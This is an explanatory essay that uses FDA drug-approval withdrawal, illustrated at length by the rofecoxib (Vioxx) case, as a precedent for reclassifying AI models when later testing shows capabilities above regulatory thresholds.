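# Drug Approval Withdrawal as a Precedent for Reclassifying AI Models

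## What drug approvals and AI capability findings have in common

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The FDA decides on the evidence available at the time, which is never complete. Some approved drugs later turn out to be more harmful than anyone knew, or not to help patients. The agency can then change the drug's labeling, limit who may have it, require new trials or withdraw the approval. Withdrawal of approval is a legal act, distinct from a company's own decision to stop selling a drug.

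A similar problem has arisen with artificial intelligence. Developers and government institutes test AI models for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks, and some rules impose stricter duties once a model has such an ability. A model may score below the threshold for those duties, go into wide use, and then score above it when someone tests it more skillfully. Reclassification means moving the model into the stricter class, or moving it back if the finding proves false. Regulators have decades of experience with drugs that turned out worse than expected, but very little with AI models that did.

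### What the FDA decides when it approves a drug

A drug's sponsor is the company that applies for its approval, runs or pays for the trials, and later holds the approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that the sponsor doesn't have to be the company that discovered the molecule. Testing starts in the laboratory and in animals, then moves to trials in people. Phase I trials test for toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients with the disease.

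The sponsor then files its application. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires full reports of the investigations into safety and effectiveness, a list of the drug's components, a description of how the sponsor makes it, and the proposed label. The label states the drug's uses, doses, risks and warnings, and the FDA approves it together with the drug. A team of FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews the file without repeating the trials. The agency's drug center does some limited research but leaves the testing of drugs to the companies, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*.

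The reviewers must decide whether the drug works. Congress set the standard of proof as "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its label claims. The controls matter because some patients recover on their own, some feel better because they took a pill, and a doctor who knows who got the drug may see improvement that isn't there. A control group, random assignment and blinding (not telling patients and doctors who received what) let the reviewers separate the drug's effect from these other explanations.

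For a long time the FDA generally expected two such trials, because one good result can come from chance or bias. At the customary one-sided threshold of 0.025, a drug that does nothing will pass a single trial one time in 40, and two independent trials one time in 1,600. Suppose that only one candidate drug in ten works, and that a trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time. Then about 20 percent of the drugs that pass one trial don't work, compared with under 1 percent of those that pass two. If half the candidates work, under 3 percent of the drugs that pass one trial are ineffective. The strength of the evidence from a single trial therefore depends heavily on how plausible the drug was beforehand.

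In February 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics center, announced that the agency would require only one trial by default for most products. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior officials had concerns about how the two had developed and announced the policy. The FDA's draft guidance from June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes how one rigorous trial can suffice if the sponsor adds confirmatory evidence, for instance from trials in a closely related disease. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft also cautions that the customary threshold may be too lax for a single trial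 of a drug that was unlikely to work, which matches the arithmetic above. The firm adds that the statute has not changed and already allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence, a route many approved drugs had taken. Still, an agency that relies on one trial depends more on evidence gathered after approval.

The FDA requires proof that a drug works, but every drug has adverse effects, so the agency must also judge whether the drug is "safe", which in drug law means only that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients under the conditions on the label. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) makes this judgment depend on the disease and on the other treatments available, so a risk the agency would accept in a drug for a fatal illness could lead it to reject a drug for a mild one. The judgment concerns the patient population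 as a whole, so the FDA may refuse a drug whose risks some patients would knowingly accept.

The same guidance calls some uncertainty at the time of approval "inevitable", such as how often rare serious side effects occur and whether a drug keeps working in long-term use. The FDA tolerates more uncertainty when a disease is serious and existing treatments are poor. One way it does so is accelerated approval, which allows a drug to go on sale based on a stand-in measurement while later trials check the benefit.

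Approval lets the sponsor market the drug for the uses on its label, on terms that the FDA sets. The terms may include a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US label. They may also include a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), an additional safety program for a drug whose risks the label alone will not control. The FDA may also require further studies. All of these can change after approval.

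### What a capability finding is

A capability finding is a factual conclusion, based on tests, about whether an AI model can do a specified dangerous or significant thing, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. A capability threshold is the level of ability, set by policy, at which stricter obligations apply to the model or its developer. "Below the threshold" describes how a model did on a certain test under certain conditions, but people easily confuse findings with thresholds and come to treat the phrase as describing a permanent property of the model.

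Capability findings depend heavily on the conditions of testing, including elicitation, the field's word for the prompting, tools, computing time and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of office tasks in simulated workspaces, provides a harmless example. Without extra help, the models completed between 0 and 8 percent of the tasks, and a large share of the runs ended within three steps. When given a set of "skills" (packaged instructions for the work) and a guiding prompt, the same models completed between 39 and 63 percent. Anyone who had seen only the first results would have concluded that the models were useless for office work.

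Dangerous abilities can stay hidden in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure computing work. A tester who allowed fewer tokens would have correctly recorded a failure but wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of the attack.

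A more controlled experiment from the same institute supports the same conclusion. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same set-up on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. They also drew on two sets of cybersecurity tests. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several of these fields, and newer models usually gained more than older ones. But on HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. A low score therefore sometimes does reflect low capability, and testers can check by raising the budget until the score stops rising. If they stop sooner, the score is only a lower bound. Even a score that has leveled off may reflect the set-up, since other tools or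 another way of spending the budget might have raised it.

This measurement problem becomes a regulatory one when a rule sets a capability threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. If the threshold were 20 percent, the model would be below it in the first test and above it in the second because the testers allowed more tokens. The second test is not very expensive by the standards of a drug trial. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit each cost less than $60, and about $10 on average, although a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

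### How far the comparison goes

An FDA approval and a finding that an AI model falls below a capability threshold both let a product go out on ordinary terms, and in both cases the company that wants this result supplies most of the evidence. Sponsors run the drug trials. AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, and government testers add some. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI, had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026 and had a staff of about 30, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. It also had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A drug sponsor must file with the FDA before it begins testing a new drug in people, so the agency knows that the trial exists, but AI developers in the United States have no comparable general duty to announce a test before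 they run it.

Drug approvals and AI capability findings both unavoidably rest on incomplete evidence. Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after very large numbers of people take a drug. AI testers can't try every prompt, tool and budget, and users keep inventing new ones after release.

Later evidence can then undermine either decision. Congress listed the grounds on which the FDA must withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. One ground covers "tests by new methods", along with tests by methods that did not seem reasonably applicable at the time of approval. It applies if the new results, taken together with the old evidence, leave the drug "not shown to be safe". The FDA must find that the original showing of safety no longer holds, but it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. A model that fails a capability test under old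 elicitation and passes under new elicitation is in much the same position, because the first test may have been fair by the standards of its day.

The two decisions do differ in their logic. Approval requires evidence that a drug works and is worth its risks, whereas a below-threshold finding records that testers tried to get a model to do something and failed. If the finding is that the model cannot do the task at all, one genuine success refutes it, while the case against a drug often rests on a difference in rates across thousands of patients. A capability threshold itself also takes no account of benefits, so a model that can do the dangerous task crosses the threshold however useful it is otherwise.

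The main difference is that withdrawing approval takes a drug off the lawful market, while reclassifying a model usually leaves it in use and adds duties for its developer. The closer counterpart in drug regulation is therefore often a milder measure, such as a new boxed warning, a narrower set of approved uses, or a REMS that limits who may supply or receive the drug. When Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software, it voluntarily limited access to a handful of partner companies. No regulator had reclassified the model, but the restriction was much more like allowing only certain hospitals to give a drug than like taking the drug off the market. Anyone who treats withdrawal as the only precedent will probably overstate what a developer stands to lose from reclassification, and perhaps how hard it will fight.

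Officials and scientists still refer to the FDA when they discuss AI. On May 6, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said that day that the administration was studying a possible order under which new models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump signed in June provided only for voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. In July, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, again ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). But in October, Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants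 an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wants an approval system like the FDA's.

Carpenter and Ezell, who doubt that FDA-style approval would suit AI without changes, complained in 2024 that the debate relied largely on "vague metaphors". Hassett's remark is a fair example. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, which is not the same as proving it safe in the everyday sense, and it sometimes has to reverse that judgment. The public debate has also been mostly about review before release, but much of the FDA's work comes after approval, when the first difficulty is noticing that something has gone wrong.

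## How evidence against an approved drug comes to light

### What trials before approval miss

Most trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Such trials will usually miss a harm that strikes one patient in several thousand or takes two years to develop. The volunteers also differ from the people who later take the drug. Trial organizers often exclude the very old, the very ill and anyone on certain other medicines, partly because a uniform group makes the drug's effect easier to see, but doctors then prescribe the drug to all of these people. According to *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002), the FDA approved cisapride for night-time reflux in adults, but many pediatricians gave it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died.

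If n patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular injury, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk of that injury is about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three." If the true risk is p per patient, the chance that all n escape injury is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small risks, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

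If an injury doesn't occur in any of 3,000 patients who take a drug, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000. A drug that injures one patient in 1,200 could therefore complete its trials with no cases, and if two million people then took it, it would injure more than 1,600 of them. A drug that injures one in 10,000 has about a 74 percent chance of injuring no one among 3,000 patients. The bound depends on how many patients took the drug for long enough for the injury to appear. If half of the 3,000 received a placebo, the bound rises to 1 in 500. If only 300 patients stayed on the drug for a year, the trials can't exclude a 1 percent risk of a harm that takes a year to appear.

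The rule also assumes that doctors would recognize a single case as caused by the drug. That is reasonable for an injury that almost never happens otherwise, but in any large trial some patients will have heart attacks whatever they take. If 10 patients in 1,000 have one each year without the drug and 15 in 1,000 have one with it, a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group would record, on average, 15 heart attacks in the control group and 22 or 23 in the drug group. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of significance.

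### Reports from doctors and patients

Once a drug is on sale, the first signs of a safety problem often come from spontaneous reports. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused an injury can tell the FDA or the manufacturer, which must normally pass the report on to the FDA. Before 2026 the agency processed about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, spread over seven databases. It has been merging these into one system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. PharmTech (2026) dates the system to March 11. The FDA now publishes the reports in real time instead of quarterly.

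Spontaneous reports are good at revealing rare and strange events because they draw on everyone who takes the drug. Analysts search them for pairs of drug and injury that appear together unusually often, a method called disproportionality analysis. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a given injury by the same share for other drugs. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a ratio of 8.43 for the cancer drug ribociclib and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm. A ratio that high justifies investigation, but it doesn't mean that ribociclib multiplies the risk by eight, because it compares only reports and doesn't account for how many people took each drug.

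The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* describes these limits. The agency doesn't require proof that the drug caused the reported event. When a report lists several drugs and several reactions, nothing in it connects any one drug to any one reaction. Publicity about a side effect can bring in more reports of it, and a widely used drug will collect many reports simply because many people take it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) gives an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported. Because the reports cover an unknown fraction of cases and the number of users is also unknown, nobody can use them to calculate how often a drug causes an injury.

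This is why a common injury can be much harder to detect than a rare one, even when it does far more damage. Imagine that a million people take a drug for a year. It causes liver failure in 100 of them, when only a handful would otherwise have had it, and it raises the number of heart attacks from 10,000 to 15,000. If doctors report one liver failure in ten, the FDA receives about ten reports of something it expected almost never to see, and a reviewer will probably notice. The drug also caused 5,000 extra heart attacks, 50 times the number of liver failures. But a doctor who sees a heart attack in, say, a 65-year-old with arthritis blames age or smoking and has no reason to report it. Even if the reports did arrive, the FDA would not know exactly how many to expect. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore recommends using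 health-care databases for events that are already common, such as heart disease and cancer.

### Health records, new trials and pooled analyses

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a national system that would use health-care data to find the risks of marketed drugs, and the agency launched its Sentinel Initiative the following year, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. Sentinel draws on insurance claims and medical records. Analysts can compare hospital admissions among people who started a drug with admissions among similar people who started a different drug for the same condition. The records include heart attacks that nobody blamed on the drug and users who came to no harm, so analysts can calculate the rate of heart attacks among the drug's users.

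Studies based on insurance claims can mislead because doctors don't prescribe drugs at random. If doctors prefer a new painkiller for their frailer patients, its users will have more heart attacks even if the drug doesn't cause them. Analysts adjust for the differences they can see, but claims reveal little about smoking, diet or aspirin bought without a prescription. The remaining differences between patients could account for a 20 percent increase in risk, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold one.

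Claims and medical records can reveal a drug's harms much sooner than spontaneous reports. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* looked back through a European network of these records and concluded that the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks was detectable in 2000, or 2001 at the latest. The signal appeared in spontaneous reports about four years later. However, the investigators already knew which drug and which injury to look for. A regulator who screens 1,000 harmless pairs of drug and injury at the 5 percent significance level should expect about 50 false alarms.

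A new randomized trial gives the most convincing evidence, because doctors' preferences don't decide who gets the drug. It's also the main way to learn that a drug doesn't work, so the FDA requires confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. But such trials are hard to arrange. One may take thousands of patients and several years, the sponsor usually pays, and few people would volunteer for a trial whose only purpose was to see whether a drug hurts them. Some of the best evidence of harm has therefore come from trials with another aim, such as one that tested whether rofecoxib prevented colon polyps. Psaty (2004) told the Senate that sponsors should do large, long-term trials early in the approval process. That would catch more harms before millions of people were exposed, but patients would wait longer for the drugs that turn out to be fine.

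Pooling existing trials is cheaper. Five one-year trials with 1,500 patients in each group would come close to the 7,700 per group needed in the heart attack example. Analysts compare the patients within each trial and then combine the differences, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. But pooling adds patients without extending the follow-up, so ten six-month trials still provide no data on the second year. Investigators may also have recorded heart attacks carelessly in trials designed to measure pain relief, and sponsors may be withholding unpublished results. Analysts who choose which trials and which injuries to count after seeing the data can get a misleading answer without intending to.

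### How often the FDA revises its judgment, and how late

Lasser and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how often serious harms emerge after approval. They searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of drug labels, for new boxed warnings on any of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They also counted drugs that left the market for safety reasons, whether the FDA or the manufacturer initiated the withdrawal. By 2000, 45 drugs had gained a boxed warning and 16 had left the market. Five had done both, so 56 drugs, or 10.2 percent, were affected.

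That figure understates the risk for a new drug, because many of the 548 had been on sale for only a few years. After adjusting for this, Lasser and colleagues estimated a 20 percent chance that a drug would gain a boxed warning or leave the market within 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years of approval, and half of the withdrawals came within two. The painkiller benoxaprofen was on the market for about four months, while the antihistamine terfenadine, which was dangerous in combination with other medicines, remained for almost 13 years.

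A warning can come later than the discovery of the harm, however. Timolol, metoprolol and atenolol, three blood-pressure drugs of the same type, received the same boxed warning about stopping treatment suddenly, but they received it in 1983, 1985 and 1987 respectively, and three related drugs had no such warning. Some harms were also known when the drug was approved. The FDA approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite reports of heart-rhythm disturbances and two possible deaths, and the drug left the market two years later. The delays in the study therefore include both the time it took to find a problem and the time it took to act on it. The FDA said that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

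In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, including 39 biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 3 safety withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 public safety communications from the FDA. These 123 events affected 71 products, or 32 percent, and the median time to the first event was 4.2 years. This rate isn't directly comparable with Lasser's much lower one, because nearly half of the events were communications, which Lasser and colleagues didn't count.

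Downing told Pharmacy Times that the many new findings showed that the FDA takes its duty to monitor drugs seriously, although patients had taken the drugs for years before the risks became clear. Both points seem right. A high number of findings can mean that the agency approves drugs too easily, that it watches them closely afterwards, or both, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Recent figures for cancer drugs have the same ambiguity. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took some safety action on 36 of them, or 69 percent, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Only 6 drugs gained a boxed warning, and 2 left the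 market for safety reasons. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Perhaps the safety analyses uncovered more harms, or perhaps the FDA asks for them when it already suspects a problem.

New findings also keep emerging for years after approval. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents After Their Initial FDA Approval* (Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every version of the labels of 37 cancer drugs that had reached the market at least ten years earlier. The average label began with 5.1 serious warnings and had 8.5 after a decade. Thirty of the drugs received at least one new warning five or more years after approval. Only two received a new boxed warning that late, which suggests that the gravest problems in this group mostly surfaced earlier. Four drugs ended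 up with fewer boxed warnings than they had started with.

*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs removed entirely from the US market from 1955 to 2026. Many were only obsolete or unprofitable, so the total does not show how many proved unsafe. The division into 78 drugs that the FDA withdrew and 88 that manufacturers discontinued must also be interpreted with care, because the first group includes rofecoxib, which its own manufacturer withdrew.

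### Approvals made just before a deadline

Approvals made under review deadlines may be more likely to need correcting. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency aims to finish 90 percent of its reviews within a set time, which was six months for priority drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the act gained a boxed warning or left the market over safety, compared with 21.2 before it. Closer monitoring in later years could account for some of that increase.

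In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before their deadlines went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, Carpenter admitted the mistakes but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others (about 11). Because these counts are so small, a few wrong entries mattered a great deal.

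In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the effects of FDA review deadlines, using data on 337 drugs. The deadlines had changed the FDA's behavior. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a pattern absent before the limits existed. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The withdrawal figure is probably less reliable because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons.

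Difficult applications take longer to review, so the drugs approved just before a deadline may have been more likely to cause trouble anyway. Carpenter and colleagues tested this by comparing them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and the difference remained. They suspect that haste cuts short the final discussions about a drug's label and how to manage its risks. Downing and colleagues found that the rate of safety events was 1.9 times as high after near-deadline approvals. But they found less than half the usual rate among products reviewed in under 200 days, so a quick review isn't dangerous in itself, and easy applications probably go through faster. The link between deadlines and later safety problems looks fairly solid, though how much of it comes from rushing is still uncertain.

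## Rofecoxib: from the first warning sign to withdrawal

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was on the US market from May 1999 to September 2004. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it. Merck had the first strong evidence of a heart risk by March 2000. The case is unusually well documented because patients' lawsuits made internal memos and unpublished trial data public.

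### Approval and the VIGOR trial

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood clot, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed rofecoxib to block COX-2 without blocking COX-1.

Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate in November 2004 that the agency gave rofecoxib a priority review because the drug was expected to cause fewer stomach problems than older painkillers. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. The evidence for the stomach benefit came from endoscopy, in which doctors look for ulcers with a camera. But endoscopy finds ulcers in 15 to 30 percent of people who regularly take the older drugs, while only 2 to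 4 percent a year have symptoms, bleeding or worse. So Merck ran a much larger trial, VIGOR, to find out whether rofecoxib prevented the problems that patients would notice.

In *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. They followed the patients for a median of nine months. As Merck had hoped, serious stomach events were less common with rofecoxib, at 2.1 per 100 patient-years compared with 4.5 for naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the rofecoxib patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients. In both groups, 0.2 percent of patients died from cardiovascular causes.

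Bombardier and colleagues described this difference as a lower rate of heart attacks with naproxen, which they could do because VIGOR had no placebo group. According to Kweder, people with rheumatoid arthritis would have been in pain for months on a placebo and would have dropped out. That was a good reason, but a trial that compares two active drugs measures only the ratio between them. The complete figures, which the FDA made public in 2001, showed five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib. Rofecoxib might have multiplied the risk by five, or it might have had no effect while naproxen prevented 80 percent of heart attacks. Both drugs could also have contributed, for example if rofecoxib tripled the risk and naproxen cut it by 40 percent. Drazen (2005), the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, added chance as another possible explanation.

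There was some reason to think that naproxen protects the heart. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, the blood cells that start clots, and naproxen also blocks COX-1. The VIGOR investigators had allowed for such an effect when they planned the trial. But there was also reason to suspect rofecoxib, because it blocks COX-2, the body's main source of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots. A drug that reduces prostacyclin without blocking COX-1, which promotes clotting, could plausibly cause heart attacks. The VIGOR paper didn't discuss this possibility, though Drazen wrote that early evidence for it had appeared at about the time the trial ended.

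The paper offered some further reassurance. About 4 percent of the patients had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for daily aspirin but weren't taking it, because VIGOR excluded aspirin users. These patients had 38 percent of the heart attacks. Among everyone else, the difference in heart attack rates between the drugs was not statistically significant. A doctor could reasonably have concluded that rofecoxib was safe for most people and that the others needed aspirin as well. Merck changed its ongoing trials to let patients take low-dose aspirin.

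### Fourteen months of bargaining over the label

Merck gave the VIGOR findings to the FDA in June 2000, and an advisory committee discussed them in February 2001. The label did not change until April 11, 2002. Grassley (2004), who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, complained that Merck had marketed the drug aggressively during these 22 months, while most doctors and patients knew little about the trial.

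The FDA and Merck spent the last 14 of those months negotiating. Kweder described the talks at a second Senate hearing in March 2005, which KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* summarized. Merck rejected several of the FDA's proposals, and the FDA rejected many of Merck's. Before approval, the FDA could refuse to let the drug on the market until the label satisfied it. Once the drug was on sale, the FDA could not dictate the wording. It could threaten to start proceedings to withdraw the approval, or ask the health secretary to declare the drug an imminent hazard, but it had few milder options.

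The threat of withdrawal probably wasn't very credible. The FDA would have had to argue that a drug that halved serious stomach events should be withdrawn because of about two dozen heart attacks in a trial with no placebo group. Merck therefore risked little by holding out for softer wording. Merck said it had worked diligently with the FDA to give physicians accurate information. Former FDA official Scott Gottlieb partly blamed the agency, saying it used its existing powers poorly and often worded its label proposals badly. Kweder said that the power to dictate label content "would be very helpful", according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*. Congress granted a version of that power in 2007.

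The revised label finally described the higher rate of heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose. It also reported that a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no increase in cardiovascular risk after 14 months. At the same time, the FDA approved rofecoxib at 25 milligrams for rheumatoid arthritis, so the revision also gave Merck a new use to advertise.

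The new information went into the label's "Precautions" and other sections but not into "Warnings", where an FDA medical reviewer had wanted it. Graham (2004) said in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Graham was then a senior scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety and a fierce critic of the agency, but even Kweder conceded that the FDA had failed to make the risk prominent in doctors' minds.

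### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Nobody ran a large trial mainly to find out whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks. The FDA relied instead on placebo-controlled trials that Merck had started in the hope of selling the drug for other conditions, and asked the company to submit the heart data from them. The decisive trial was APPROVe, which tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent colon polyps from coming back.

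*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial in which 1,287 patients received 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, half the VIGOR dose, and 1,299 received a placebo. An outside committee that didn't know who had received which treatment reviewed every possible heart attack, stroke or other serious clot.

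| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Heart attacks | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Rofecoxib caused about 16 extra events for every 1,000 patients who took it for up to three years, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*. Because rofecoxib was compared with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference.

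The trial's safety board recommended stopping about two months before the planned end. Merck called the FDA on September 27, 2004, met officials the next day and told them it would take rofecoxib off the market. It announced the decision on September 30. The FDA never began proceedings to withdraw the approval. Graham testified that the agency had approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis only that August, and that none of the senior managers at a September 22 meeting saw a safety problem that needed attention.

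Kweder overstated the FDA's role when she told the Senate that the findings resulted from the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. APPROVe began enrolling patients in February 2000, before VIGOR had finished, to test whether rofecoxib prevented polyps. Merck's procedure for reviewing heart events dated from 1998. The FDA did insist on seeing the results, but it might have waited much longer for an answer if Merck had not hoped to sell rofecoxib for polyps.

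Merck pointed out that the risk seemed to appear only after 18 months. In the first half of the trial, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had events, compared with 24 and 6 in the second half. If that pattern was real, it helped Merck a good deal, because it meant that short trials could not have revealed the danger and that the many people who took rofecoxib for a few weeks or months had little to fear.

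The evidence for a delay was weak, however. Bresalier and colleagues had not planned to split the results at 18 months. After that point, the event rate rose only from 1.33 to 1.71 per 100 patient-years among rofecoxib patients, but fell from 1.13 to 0.38 among placebo patients. Most of the apparent change therefore came from the placebo group, and with only six events, chance could explain much of it. Heart failure and fluid in the lungs were already more common with rofecoxib after about five months. A delay would also make VIGOR's results harder to explain, because most of its patients took the drug for less than a year.

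The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included follow-up of most of the patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment. It used a somewhat different measure, which combined heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths. These events occurred in 59 patients in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk changed little over time, and the data were consistent with an early increase in risk that persisted for a year after treatment ended.

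### When the evidence was strong enough

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) argued in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that it should have happened years earlier. They combined 18 randomized trials in patients with arthritis or back pain in a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the pooled result as each new trial is added. By the end of 2000, these trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The trials of 2001 hardly changed that estimate.

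This result depends heavily on VIGOR. Before it, the pooled trials had recorded 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and showed no sign of a difference. VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with naproxen, supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks. When Jüni and colleagues looked only at comparisons with placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, which is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a tripling of the risk. They found no significant difference between the types of comparison, but with so few heart attacks, they could easily have missed a real one.

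The case for harm therefore depended on whether naproxen could explain VIGOR's result. Jüni and colleagues combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and estimated that it reduced the risk of a heart attack by 14 percent, or by 25 percent at the most favorable end of the range. Even a 25 percent reduction would cut VIGOR's fivefold difference only to 3.75 (5 × 0.75), leaving rofecoxib with nearly four times the normal risk. VIGOR's patients may have taken naproxen more regularly than ordinary patients do, which could have made its effect somewhat larger, but hardly the 80 percent needed to explain the whole difference. This argument is strong, and it made the naproxen explanation a poor one by the end of 2002. The explanation was still a reasonable guess at the end of 2000, because ten of the 11 studies date from 2002 or later and a regulator could not yet have used them.

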